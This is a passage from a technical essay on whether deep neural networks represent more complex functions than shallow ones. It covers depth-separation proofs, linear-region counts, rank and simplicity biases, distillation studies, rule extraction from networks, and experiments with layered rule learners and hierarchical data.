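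None of this carries over directly to neural networks. Håstad also proved that parity needs exponentially many AND and OR gates at any fixed depth, but Eldan and Shamir note that a neural network can compute parity with a single small hidden layer.

Researchers have proved less about threshold units with binary inputs. In *On the Power of Small-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Håstad and Goldmann show that at every depth, some functions have compact circuits but need much larger ones with one less layer. Their proof covers only shallower circuits without negative weights. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) notes that nobody has proved that circuits whose depth grows with the number of inputs can compactly represent functions that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot. Telgarsky's proof avoids this problem because a sawtooth function of a continuous input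 can have arbitrarily fine teeth.

Such fine teeth are also steep. After ten compositions the slope is 1,024, and changing x by 0.001 can turn a yes into a no, so small measurement errors would make the answer useless. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) considers functions that are easy to compute and not too steep. Proving that networks of depth 6 and moderate size can't approximate one of these functions would also prove a limit on threshold circuits of depth 4, and there is a known barrier to proving such limits. It therefore remains open how much smaller a network with many layers can be than one with only a few when approximating such functions.

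### Two hidden layers can compute everything

Mathematicians have known since the late 1980s that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute exactly the same function as any deeper one. One hidden layer isn't always enough, because it can't compute the largest of three numbers exactly. So if networks with two hidden layers count as shallow, shallow ReLU networks can represent every function that deep ones can.

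The shallow version may be huge, however. To find the largest of ten numbers, a deep network can compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on, which takes four hidden layers and about 30 units. The explicit construction by Brunck and colleagues uses two hidden layers, with a term for every combination of one chosen number, an ordering of the other nine and a subset of eight positions. That makes 10! × 2^8, or about 929 million terms, plus more for smaller versions of the problem. They don't prove that two hidden layers need this many, so a much smaller construction might exist.

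### Depth in transformers

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, study how many layers a transformer needs for a task as its input gets longer. One such task is to follow a series of shuffles of five objects and report the final order. Like the deep parity network, a transformer can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. They prove that 4·log2(n) + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up, are enough for n shuffles, so 45 layers are enough for 1,024. The same holds for any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading the input once.

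A transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially growing width can solve only problems in the class TC0. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines these as the problems that threshold circuits of bounded depth and polynomial width can solve. If a standard but unproven conjecture is true, tracking the order of items through a series of shuffles lies outside this class.

Another task is to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. For a graph with 128 points, 32 layers are enough, but the construction also adds n³ blank symbols to the input, where n is the number of points. That is more than two million symbols for 128 points.

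Flat and layered rules differ in the shuffling task as they do in parity, because each flat rule again covers only one case. Merrill and Sabharwal use 60 different shuffles, so a flat rule set for a series of ten needs 60^9 rules, or about 10^16, for each final order. A layered rule set can combine two shuffles with a table of 3,600 rules, and it needs at most nine copies of that table.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on this task, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. They measured how many shuffles each model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling this number took about 4.8 more layers, close to the theoretical figure of 4. In models with six layers, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. According to these trends, 24 layers can handle roughly 310 shuffles, while six layers would need a width of about 2^49 to do the same, although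 this width is far beyond the four they tested. They kept only the best of several training runs for each size, so the results show what training can achieve, not its typical outcome.

### From possible functions to learned ones

These theorems compare deep and shallow networks that compute the same function, or nearly the same one, so they don't show that deep networks hold more complex knowledge. The two networks have equal function complexity, but the deep one is smaller, and for the sawtooth this makes its representation simpler.

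A better argument that deep networks hold more complex knowledge compares networks of equal size. With one input and 20 units, a single hidden layer gives at most 21 linear pieces, while ten layers of two units can give 1,024. By this measure, the deep network can compute a more complex function. However, it has only 61 weights and biases, so it can't choose all 1,024 pieces independently and instead produces them by repeating the same fold. A network with 1,024 units in one hidden layer has more than 3,000 weights and biases and can set the height of each peak separately. The deep network's sawtooth contains little information despite its many pieces, because "apply the tent map ten times" describes it completely.

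Telgarsky also points out that such functions are rare. His 2016 theorem gives only one hard function for each k. He also proves that if the labels are random and there are enough points for the network's size and depth, any given architecture will almost certainly misclassify at least a quarter of the points, whatever its weights. Depth helps with functions that have a suitable repetitive structure, so *From Approximation to Emergence* limits the conclusion to "some explicit functions".

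The theorems also concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. If the tent map's slopes were 1 and −1 instead of 2 and −2, its maximum value would be 1/2. The later layers would then receive only values up to 1/2, which the map leaves unchanged. The network would still have ten hidden layers and 20 units, but its function would have two pieces instead of 1,024.

Montúfar and colleagues show that sufficiently small changes to a network's weights never reduce its number of linear regions. Randomly chosen weights therefore have some chance of producing any number of regions the network can attain, though Montúfar and colleagues acknowledge that this chance may be very small. The average number of regions can be far below the maximum. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites work by Hanin and Rolnick that bounds this average.

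Training does sometimes use depth. In one example by Montúfar and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers of 10 units learned a curved boundary more accurately, and with more linear pieces, than a network with one layer of 20. The shuffling experiments are stronger evidence because the number of layers that training needed grew roughly as the theory predicts. But a transformer that is deep enough for a task may still not learn a general method. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that transformers learn one for graph connectivity only with the right training data.

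## How complex the functions learned by deep networks are

A network with ten hidden layers can compute a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces, but only if its weights are exactly right. To find out whether ordinary training produces functions that make this much use of depth, researchers have counted linear regions in trained networks, measured how many dimensions the hidden activations fill, tested how well the networks' outputs compress, and tried to copy deep networks into shallow ones. Much of this work dates from before 2025 and used small networks. Depth can also raise one of these measures while lowering another.

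### Linear regions after training

One can count exactly how many linear regions a network's function has along a straight line through the input space. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) reports these counts for fully connected ReLU networks that classify MNIST digits, using lines through the origin and a random training image. Before training, the number of regions along a line was close to the number of units in the network. It fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but stayed close to its initial value throughout. The trained networks were 95% to 98% accurate.

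A ReLU network with three hidden layers of 32 units can produce a sawtooth with 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 linear pieces, while one with a single hidden layer of 96 units can produce at most 97. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained a network with the three-layer design on MNIST and found roughly 96 pieces along a line, about as many as the single layer could have and far fewer than depth allows.

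A new region starts wherever a unit switches on or off, which happens when its net input crosses 0. In the sawtooth network, one unit in the tenth layer switches 512 times as x goes from 0 to 1, because the layers below make its net input cross 0 repeatedly. Switching this often requires either very steep changes or weights and biases that fit together precisely. With random weights, a typical unit in any layer switches about once along a line, and training doesn't seem to change this much. The fit is also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared.

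MNIST may not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on tasks where more regions should help. In one experiment, they replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones. In another, they trained a network to learn random yes-or-no labels for points in a plane. For a network with 96 units and two inputs, their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The number of regions rose as the network learned more random labels, but only by a small factor, and training failed on the largest set of points.

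Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, have since counted every region within a bounded part of the input space for small ReLU networks trained on growing sets of randomly labelled points. Networks trained on harder tasks had markedly fewer regions, although they could in principle have had just as many. On the hardest tasks, the networks often also failed to form useful boundaries between the classes. A low region count can therefore mean either that a simple function was good enough or that training failed to find the complex function the task required.

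According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the average number of linear regions grows similarly in deep and shallow networks with the same number of units, and some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest slightly more regions in the shallow ones. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates that, with layers of 128 units, going from depth 2 to depth 4 increases the number of regions only from about 4,400 to 7,060, while the theoretical upper limit rises from 6.6 × 10^7 to 4.4 × 10^15.

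Hanin and Rolnick's theorem is only about averages over random weights, and it includes constants that could grow during training. Their experiments suggest that the constants don't grow in small, fully connected networks. They expected similar results for convolutional networks and networks with residual connections, but hadn't worked out the details.

Counting regions over the whole input space would also be of little use for measuring the effect of depth in a network with many inputs. With 784 inputs, a single hidden layer of 96 units generally has a region for every combination of units that are on and off, or 2^96 regions. No arrangement of 96 units can have more, so splitting them into several layers cannot raise the count. Only counts along lines and planes can show a difference, and these cover a tiny part of the space. Later research has therefore concentrated on the regions near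 real data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which the number of regions near the training data dropped quite suddenly late in training, just as the networks became harder to fool with small changes to the input.

### Depth and low-rank representations

Training may not use most of the complexity that depth makes available, and it might even favour simple solutions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues argue in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (2021) that this bias becomes stronger with depth, at least in one sense of "simple".

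Their measure is the effective rank of a network's embeddings, which are the activations in its last hidden layer. They run a set of inputs through the network, calculate how similar each pair of embeddings is, and arrange the similarities in a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how much the embeddings vary along each of several independent directions. Scaled so that they add up to 1, the values p1, p2, … give

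effective rank = −(p1·ln p1 + p2·ln p2 + …)

If the embeddings vary equally along four directions, each p is 0.25 and the effective rank is 1.39. If one direction has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is only 0.17.

Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks with 1 to 16 layers. Deeper networks tended to have a lower effective rank, even before any training. They still had a lower effective rank after being trained to zero error on the training examples. The pattern held for seven choices of activation function, including none. In one experiment, though, networks with 4 and 8 layers did better on new cases than those with more or fewer layers.

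In another experiment, Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks on linear functions, which are simple enough for a network with no hidden layers to compute. Shallow networks learned them perfectly, but deep networks did worse as the number of layers grew, especially when the outputs depended on many independent combinations of the inputs. Huh and colleagues tried many training settings, but they acknowledge that a better training method might enable deep networks to learn these functions.

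Huh and colleagues say they claim simplicity only for the embeddings, not for the function. The last hidden layer of the ten-layer sawtooth network, for example, has only two units, so its embeddings vary along at most two directions, yet the function has 1,024 pieces. Effective rank therefore describes only one layer's representation. When the rank is low, extracted rules about the last hidden layer might be short, while the rules that connect this layer to the inputs remain long.

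*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) proves that when very deep networks have a penalty on large weights, the best solutions are functions with close to the lowest rank that can fit the data. If rank 1 is enough, one of the hidden layers, though not necessarily the last, also has activations of approximately rank 1. The proof concerns the best possible weights, which training may not reach. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies the training process in a simplified model, where the effective rank of the outputs falls steadily as layers are added but rises with larger initial weights.

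Training settings, as well as depth, can cause low rank. In *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues find that ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the weight matrices towards low rank, more strongly when the learning rate is higher or each training step uses fewer examples. A comparison of deep and shallow networks that doesn't keep such settings the same may attribute the effects of these settings to depth.

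### Functions whose answers compress well

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measure the complexity of the function a network computes. They use Boolean functions of seven inputs, each of which can be written as a list of 128 outputs, one for each combination of inputs. There are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38.

Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so researchers use a substitute based on Lempel–Ziv compression. It scans a list from one end to the other and counts the new pieces needed to describe it. Repeats of earlier stretches add little to the count, so a list that alternates between 0 and 1 needs far fewer pieces than a list of coin tosses.

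They first set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Any particular simple function came up far more often than any particular complex one, with each additional bit of complexity roughly halving the probability. But each additional bit also doubles the number of functions, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function of high or low complexity. By contrast, a function picked at random from all 2^128 possible functions would almost certainly be complex.

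Earlier studies had reported this bias but couldn't vary it, so they couldn't rule out other explanations for why networks predict new cases well. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using tanh units and starting from much larger weights. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones. The researchers then trained the original and modified networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the modified network made far more mistakes and typically learned functions more complex than the target. When the target was very complex, both networks did badly.

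This is good evidence that training tends to find simple functions, but we can learn little from it about depth because all the networks had ten layers. The only comparison of depths in the main experiments uses images, and its results suggest the opposite of the work on rank. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, tanh networks with more layers did worse on new images. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias towards simplicity, since adding layers and enlarging the initial weights both make such a network's output change more erratically with its input. However, they demonstrate the change in complexity only for larger weights, not for additional layers.

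The two findings are compatible, because a function can change erratically even if its embeddings vary along only a few directions. Together they suggest that there is no general rule for whether depth makes learned functions simpler. The effect depends on the activation function, the initial weights and the measure of complexity.

Parity compresses well but needs as many flat rules as any function can, so a bias towards compressible functions is not a bias towards short rule sets. The bias also doesn't mean that training will find parity easily, because a function's complexity only sets an upper limit on its probability, and some simple functions are much less probable than the limit allows.

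### Copying a deep network into a shallow one

If a shallow network can compute the same function as a deep network of similar size, the function doesn't require depth. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) tested this by training shallow networks on the outputs of deep ones instead of the original labels. These outputs contain more information than a label. For a picture of a truck, a deep network might give "truck" a high score, "car" a moderate one and "frog" almost nothing, and the shallow network can learn from all three scores. The deep network can also label any number of additional examples.

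Shallow networks trained this way performed about as well on phoneme recognition and CIFAR-10 as deep networks had. Ba and Caruana concluded that depth may make learning easier without always being essential. Hanin and Rolnick cite this result as evidence that the functions deep networks learn in practice may not use the full power of depth, and their own region counts are consistent with that.

Urban, Caruana and others returned to CIFAR-10 under stricter conditions in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016). The model to copy was an ensemble of the best deep convolutional networks they could train. They limited the shallow networks to about as many weights as the deep ones and searched systematically for good training settings. This time the shallow networks were much less accurate than the ensemble. Only copies with several convolutional layers came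 close to its accuracy, although they didn't need to be as deep as the networks in the ensemble.

If a small shallow network successfully copies a deep one, the deep network's function has a compact shallow version. The copy must be small because a large enough shallow network can approximate practically any function. It must also closely match the deep network's outputs, which accuracy alone doesn't establish.

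When a shallow network fails to copy a deep one, the function may need a much larger shallow network, as the sawtooth does, or a compact shallow version may exist that training can't find. Urban and colleagues put a lot of effort into the training settings because of this second possibility. A careful search makes it less likely but can't rule it out.

Convolution makes the CIFAR-10 result harder to interpret. Without weights shared across the image, a network has to learn a separate detector for each position, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to depth. Copies with several convolutional layers did better than copies with only one, which is better evidence that depth helps. For natural images, a few convolutional layers seem to be necessary in a network of a given size, while the many additional layers of the deepest networks may mainly make training easier.

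### Patterns of inputs that act together

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University measures complexity by how many inputs act together, and its measure resembles a set of rules. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), Ren, Li and colleagues report that a sufficiently trained network's output on a given case can be written as the sum of a small number of patterns of inputs acting together.

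The method masks some of the inputs, for example by replacing parts of an image with a neutral colour, and records how the output changes. Suppose a network's score for "cat" is 0 when both the ears and the whiskers are masked, 1 when only the ears are visible, 0 when only the whiskers are visible, and 4 when both are. The ears contribute 1 and the whiskers contribute nothing, so the remaining 3 must come from the combination. The group calls this an AND interaction of order 2, because it involves two inputs. In general, the interaction of a set S of inputs is

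I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where v(T) is the output when only the inputs in T are visible, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. For the example, this gives 4 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 3. The interactions of all the subsets always add up to the network's output.

Some functions are simpler to describe with OR interactions than with AND interactions. If the output is 1 whenever at least one of eight inputs is present, describing it takes 255 AND interactions, one for every non-empty combination of inputs, but only one OR interaction. The group therefore splits the output into a part explained by ANDs and a part explained by ORs.

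A network with n inputs can have up to 2^n AND interactions, but the group reports that only a few have a considerable effect. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) cites a proof that this holds for most well-trained networks under certain common conditions. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) describes training in two phases. In the first, interactions among many inputs, which are mostly noise left over from the random initial weights, fade. In the second, the network learns interactions among more and more inputs, and the later, more complex ones are associated with overfitting.

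If this is right, the function's behaviour on a given case is simple in a way that rules can express. But there are good reasons not to treat these patterns as the network's knowledge.

The sum is exact for any function. With ten inputs there are 1,024 ways of masking them and 1,024 terms to adjust, so even random outputs fit perfectly. Exact agreement is therefore no evidence that a network works with these patterns. Only the claim that few of them matter is informative about the network, and that claim depends partly on the method. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) explains that the procedure chooses the split between ANDs and ORs that makes the list as short as possible. This is reasonable for finding a compact description, but many other splits fit equally well.

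The group acknowledges that high-order interactions are also very sensitive to noise. Calculating an interaction of ten inputs means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error of about 0.01, the interaction has an error of about 0.32. The group removes part of the output as noise before calculating the interactions. When it compared the number of interactions with the number its theory predicts, it counted only those up to a certain order. A network that did depend on many inputs at once would be hard to recognize with this method.

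The patterns also depend on what replaces a masked input, and the masked images may be unlike any of the training images. Each list describes a single case, so explaining a network's general behaviour would require combining lists from many cases. The group concedes that no theory guarantees its definition of a concept matches how people think.

Parity on eight inputs has 255 AND interactions when all the inputs are 1 and masking sets an input to 0. The largest has a magnitude of 128, and together they sum to 0, the correct output. Parity is therefore about as complex by this measure as it is by flat rule count. Like other black-box methods, this one could help compare the functions learned by networks of different depths, but the reported sparsity is a finding about trained networks in general.

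### What language models do with their layers

The networks in most of these experiments had a few hundred or a few thousand units, whereas large language models have dozens of transformer layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deeper language models use their extra layers to combine results into longer chains of steps, or only spread the same steps over more layers. They studied models from the openly available Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families.

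In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Researchers can therefore measure how much each layer contributes and see what happens when it is skipped. In the models studied, layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first half. Skipping a layer in the second half also had much less effect on later calculations and on the model's predictions.

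Csordás and colleagues then looked at questions that require several steps, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the country it is in. If models used depth to build one result on another, questions with more steps should rely on later layers, but the researchers found no evidence that they do.

In their most direct test, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict a deeper model's residual stream from a shallower model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both models. If the deeper model had first done everything the shallower one does and then computed something new, the shallower model's last layer should have matched a layer partway through the deeper model. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kinds of computation over more layers and uses the extra ones for finer adjustments.

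A linear map can show that two layers hold similar information, but it can miss small differences that matter for difficult questions. Failing to find chains of steps also doesn't prove that there are none. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones, trained more heavily on reasoning, might behave differently.

The results are still a reason not to treat the number of layers as a measure of how many steps a computation has. If a model with 80 layers performs much the same steps as one with 40, a method that describes every layer would produce about twice as much text without adding any knowledge.

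Transformers can learn to use depth when a task requires it, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's shuffling experiments. Ordinary text may seldom require such long chains of steps in one pass. A language model can also write down intermediate results and read them back, which lets it take more steps without more layers.

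## Whether extracted rules can explain the accuracy gained from depth

Deep networks may not use all their depth, but they are often more accurate than shallow ones, and Bologna and Hayashi suggested that extracted rules could help show why. The gain in accuracy comes from cases on which the deep and shallow networks give different answers, so the rules extracted from each network have to reproduce its answers on those cases, including the wrong ones. If the shallow network's rules gave the right answer where the network itself errs, the difference to be explained would disappear.

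The rules must also show what the deep network does differently on these cases. Suppose both networks' rules classify an image as an 8 if there is ink at point A and none at point B, but the deep network's rule also requires no ink at point C. If the images that only the deep network gets right are 5s with ink at C, the extra condition explains the gain. The same difference should appear when the networks are retrained from new random weights. Otherwise it explains only why one particular network beat another, which might have nothing to do with depth.

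### Seventeen images against sixty-seven

These requirements are demanding, as the networks that Bologna and Hayashi trained to tell 5s from 8s show. The bagged ensembles misclassified about 26 of the 1,866 test images and the deep networks about 9, a difference of 0.93 percentage points in accuracy. They therefore gave different answers on about 17 to 35 images, depending on how many errors they shared. But the rules extracted from the deep networks disagreed with those networks on about 67 images, and no rule covered another 63.

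The rules' approximation error is therefore about four times as large as the accuracy gain they would have to explain. The deep networks' rules were 96.06% accurate and the ensembles' rules 98.24%, so the ensembles would wrongly appear better to anyone who had only the rules.

With two classes, either the network or its rules must be right whenever they disagree, so the averages are enough to calculate how often each was right. The deep networks were right on about 66 of the 67 images where they disagreed with their rules. The ensembles disagreed with their rules on only about 22 images, but they were wrong on 7 or 8 of these, compared with about 1% of the other images. The ensembles' rules therefore fail to reproduce more than a quarter of the ensembles' 26 errors, and most of the deep networks' advantage must come from those errors.

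The rules would be certain to preserve even the ranking only if the two rule sets together disagreed with their networks on fewer than 17 images. This would require a fidelity of about 99.5% for each rule set, but the actual fidelities were 96.4% and 98.8%.

Bologna and Hayashi also report how accurate the rules are when they agree with the network: 99.57% for the deep networks and 99.00% for the bagged ensembles. These figures cover different images, so the apparent gain from depth may partly reflect which images were left out. The first figure excludes the 67 images on which the deep networks' rules disagreed with the networks, while the second excludes only 22.

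They saw no clear difference in strategy between the deep networks and the ensembles, but they compared pictures of only the 16 rules that cover the most training images in a network of each kind. Several of these rules cover more than 1,000 images each, and both kinds of network classify nearly all such images correctly. A difference that affects one test image in a hundred would more likely show up in rules that cover only a few images.

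Three other pictures show test images that a deep network classified correctly but its rules did not. In one, a 5 met every condition of a rule for 8. Bologna and Hayashi suggest that the mistake would probably disappear if the network had created more features near the edges of the digit. But the network classified this image correctly, so it must already respond to something that the rule leaves out. The extraction algorithm may have deleted the missing condition, since it removes any condition that no training image shows to be necessary.

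### Accurate rules and faithful rules

More accurate rules wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Zhou points out that researchers have often extracted rules that predict new cases better than the network they came from. Such rules can't show how the network works. Zhou also wants rules meant to show this to be consistent, meaning that rules extracted after different training sessions classify test cases the same way.

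To explain why depth improves accuracy, extracted rules need to be faithful, matching each network's outputs even when those outputs are wrong. Rules that correct a shallow network's mistakes hide part of the accuracy gained from depth. The bagged ensembles' rules corrected such mistakes on 7 or 8 images.

Extracted rules can also fail to account for all of a network's accuracy. *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* compares DCDL, a decompositional method, with rule learners that use only the network's answers or the true labels. DCDL did slightly better than the other rule learners on the CIFAR images and about as well elsewhere, but the network was more accurate than all of them, including on CIFAR.

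### Rule sets with hidden layers

Flat rules may be poorly suited to explaining the accuracy gained from depth. If depth helps because later layers can reuse concepts from earlier ones, a flat rule set leaves out that reuse. One way to test this without extraction is to learn flat and layered rule sets directly and compare them. The rules are then the model itself, so their fidelity is perfect.

*An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* (Beck and Fürnkranz, 2021) compares deep and shallow rule sets using networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. Layers of ANDs alternate with layers of ORs, and a unit uses an input only if the weight between them is 1. A network with one hidden layer is a flat rule set, since each hidden unit is an AND and the output is an OR. A network with three or five hidden layers is a layered rule set.

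All the networks learn the same way. The program starts from random weights and takes a batch of 50 training examples. It tries flipping each weight between 0 and 1, keeps the change that most improves accuracy on the batch, and repeats this until no single change helps. After going through the training data five times, it makes a final round of changes using all the examples. Better programs for learning flat rules exist, but Beck and Fürnkranz avoided them so that any difference would come from the structure of the rules.

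The main experiment used 20 artificial tasks with ten binary inputs. The correct answers came from randomly generated rule networks with five hidden layers, but a flat set of at most 20 rules could also solve each task exactly, and the shallow network was large enough to represent it. The programs were trained on half of the 1,024 possible inputs and tested on the other half, and then the halves were swapped.

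*Beyond DNF*, by Beck and Fürnkranz, also reports results on nine standard datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes two established programs for comparison, the rule learner RIPPER and the decision-tree learner CART.

| Task | 1 hidden layer | 3 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers | RIPPER | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial tasks (average of 20) | 93.9 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 96.4 |
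| Car evaluation | 85.7 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| Connect Four | 76.0 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 82.0 |
| Chess endgame | 97.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| MONK-1 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 100 | 94.8 | 89.4 |
| MONK-2 | 71.4 | 74.2 | 73.2 | 68.7 | 78.7 |
| MONK-3 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 93.9 | 97.3 |
| Mushrooms | 99.3 | 97.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 95.4 | 92.0 | 89.6 | 100 | 92.2 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.6 | 92.9 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
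| Average of the nine datasets | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 |

On the artificial tasks, the deep rule networks were about one percentage point more accurate than the shallow one, and each of the two deep designs beat it on 15 of the 20 tasks. The difference was statistically significant at the 95% level for the design with three hidden layers, but only at the 90% level for the one with five. The deep networks had two to three times as many weights as the shallow one, but this probably doesn't explain their higher accuracy. Beck and Fürnkranz also tried shallow networks with up to 500 rules, and the most accurate of these had 20.

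A gain of one percentage point is small for tasks that were generated from layered rules. RIPPER and CART don't build intermediate concepts, yet both did better than the layered networks on these tasks. A better search for rules therefore mattered at least as much as additional layers.

The network with five hidden layers was more accurate than the flat one on seven of the nine datasets, but the average gain was again less than one percentage point. The flat network was clearly better on tic-tac-toe. CART had the highest average accuracy. RIPPER only matched the five-layer network, though Beck and Fürnkranz suspect that a bug in the version they used lowered its results on Connect Four and the voting dataset.

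Beck and Fürnkranz's explanations for individual datasets are more informative than the averages. To recognize a win at tic-tac-toe, a program essentially has to list the eight possible lines of three. Usually only one other square can complete two marks in a row, so defining the pair as a separate concept saves nothing. In Connect Four, the same few discs can be part of several different lines of four, and a layered rule set could define the group once and reuse it. For the chess dataset, an expert had in effect built the hidden layers by hand, by refining high-level input concepts until a decision tree could learn the endgame from them. Learning the endgame from the positions of the pieces would be a better test of depth, but they consider this far beyond current rule learners.

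Later work has not settled the matter. *Layerwise Learning of Mixed Conjunctive and Disjunctive Rule Sets* introduces CORD, which uses a conventional rule learner to train one layer at a time and passes the results to the next layer as new inputs. On real datasets, it outperformed leading programs that learn either an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs. It usually worked best with many general concepts in the early layers, which later layers refined. But part of CORD's advantage may come from using both forms rather than from depth, since some tasks suit an OR of ANDs and others an AND of ORs. Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh (2025), in *On the Potential of Deep Symbolic Models for Classification Problems*, still describe the benefits of learned intermediate concepts for rules and decision trees as uncertain.

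### What an intermediate concept adds

One of the artificial tasks shows how an intermediate concept could improve accuracy on new cases. The smallest flat rule set that Beck and Fürnkranz give for it has nine rules and 24 conditions. Eight of the rules come from combining two concepts:

- P is true if b AND i, or c, or j.
- Q is true if i AND NOT b, or NOT d, or h.

The answer is "yes" if P and Q are both true, or if b, d, f and h are all on. P and Q can each be met in three ways, which gives nine combinations, but one is impossible because it would require b to be both on and off. The layered version has only 14 conditions.

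Suppose the training data contain no example that would reveal the rule "IF c AND h, THEN yes". A program that learns flat rules then has no evidence for adding it. But the data may well show that j AND h, j AND NOT d, and c AND NOT d each lead to "yes". From these, a program that learns layered rules can group c with j in P, and h with NOT d in Q. The resulting rule set gives the right answer for c AND h, even though that combination was not in the training data.

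The advantage grows with the number of parts. If a case has three parts and each can take ten interchangeable forms, there are 1,000 combinations but only 30 forms. A training set of 100 cases can include every form about ten times, but it lacks at least 900 of the combinations.

Grouping helps only if the forms are interchangeable. If c and j had merely looked alike in the training data, the layered rules would make mistakes that the flat ones avoid. The program must also be able to find the concepts. Beck and Fürnkranz didn't use parity as a test because its intermediate results individually give no information about the answer, so their search can't find them. DeepRED could take these intermediate results from the hidden units of the hand-built network.

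### Data built from layers of rules

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied data with interchangeable parts at every level. Their random hierarchy model generates data with production rules like those of a grammar. Each class can produce any of several groups of high-level features, each of these features can produce any of several groups of lower-level ones, and so on down to the symbols the network receives.

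In a small example with two levels, class A might produce DE or FF. D might produce gh or ii, and E might produce hg or ig. The string "ghhg" then belongs to class A, and so does "iihg", because gh and ii both stand for D. Cagnetta and colleagues call such groups synonyms, and replacing one with another never changes the class. No group can stand for two different features, so the class of a string is never ambiguous.

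The size of a task depends on the number of classes n, the number of levels L, the number of synonyms m for each class or feature, and the number of parts s in each group. A string has s^L symbols. With 8 classes, 3 levels, 8 synonyms, groups of two, and 8 different features at each level, each string has 8 symbols, and there are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, possible strings. There are only 192 production rules, 64 at each level. A flat rule set would need millions of rules because changing almost any symbol can change the class, so a rule can rarely omit a symbol.

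Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of different depths on random samples of such strings. They counted a task as learned when a network's error on new strings fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. For deep networks, the number of training examples needed was about

n × m^L

In the example, this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in 4,096 possible strings. The convolutional networks in these experiments had L + 1 layers, and fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results.

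Networks with one hidden layer needed far more data, and the number of examples they required grew in proportion to the number of possible strings, which increases exponentially with string length. In a task with two levels, doubling the numbers of symbols, classes and synonyms multiplies the number of possible strings by 16, but the number of examples a deep network needs by only 8.

The main test of shallow networks used only two levels, where the gap is still modest. It also held them to a much more lenient standard, an error rate 70% as high as that of guessing. With three levels, deep networks need thousands of examples according to the formula, while there are millions of possible strings. The test doesn't directly show how shallow networks would do with three levels.

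Depth alone did not reduce the number of examples needed to learn the task. Deep networks again needed exponentially many when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in a way that leaves the hidden features almost unchanged from their random starting point. Needing fewer examples is a different advantage from the depth separations proved by Telgarsky and others, which concern the size a network must have to represent a function. In these experiments the shallow networks were wide enough to fit all their training data, and making them wider didn't improve their accuracy on new strings.

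### How hidden layers come to treat synonyms alike

A network could find synonyms by counting. If gh and ii both stand for D, they occur equally often at any given position within each class of strings. Groups that stand for different features usually occur with different frequencies, but the differences are small, and chance variation hides them in a small sample.

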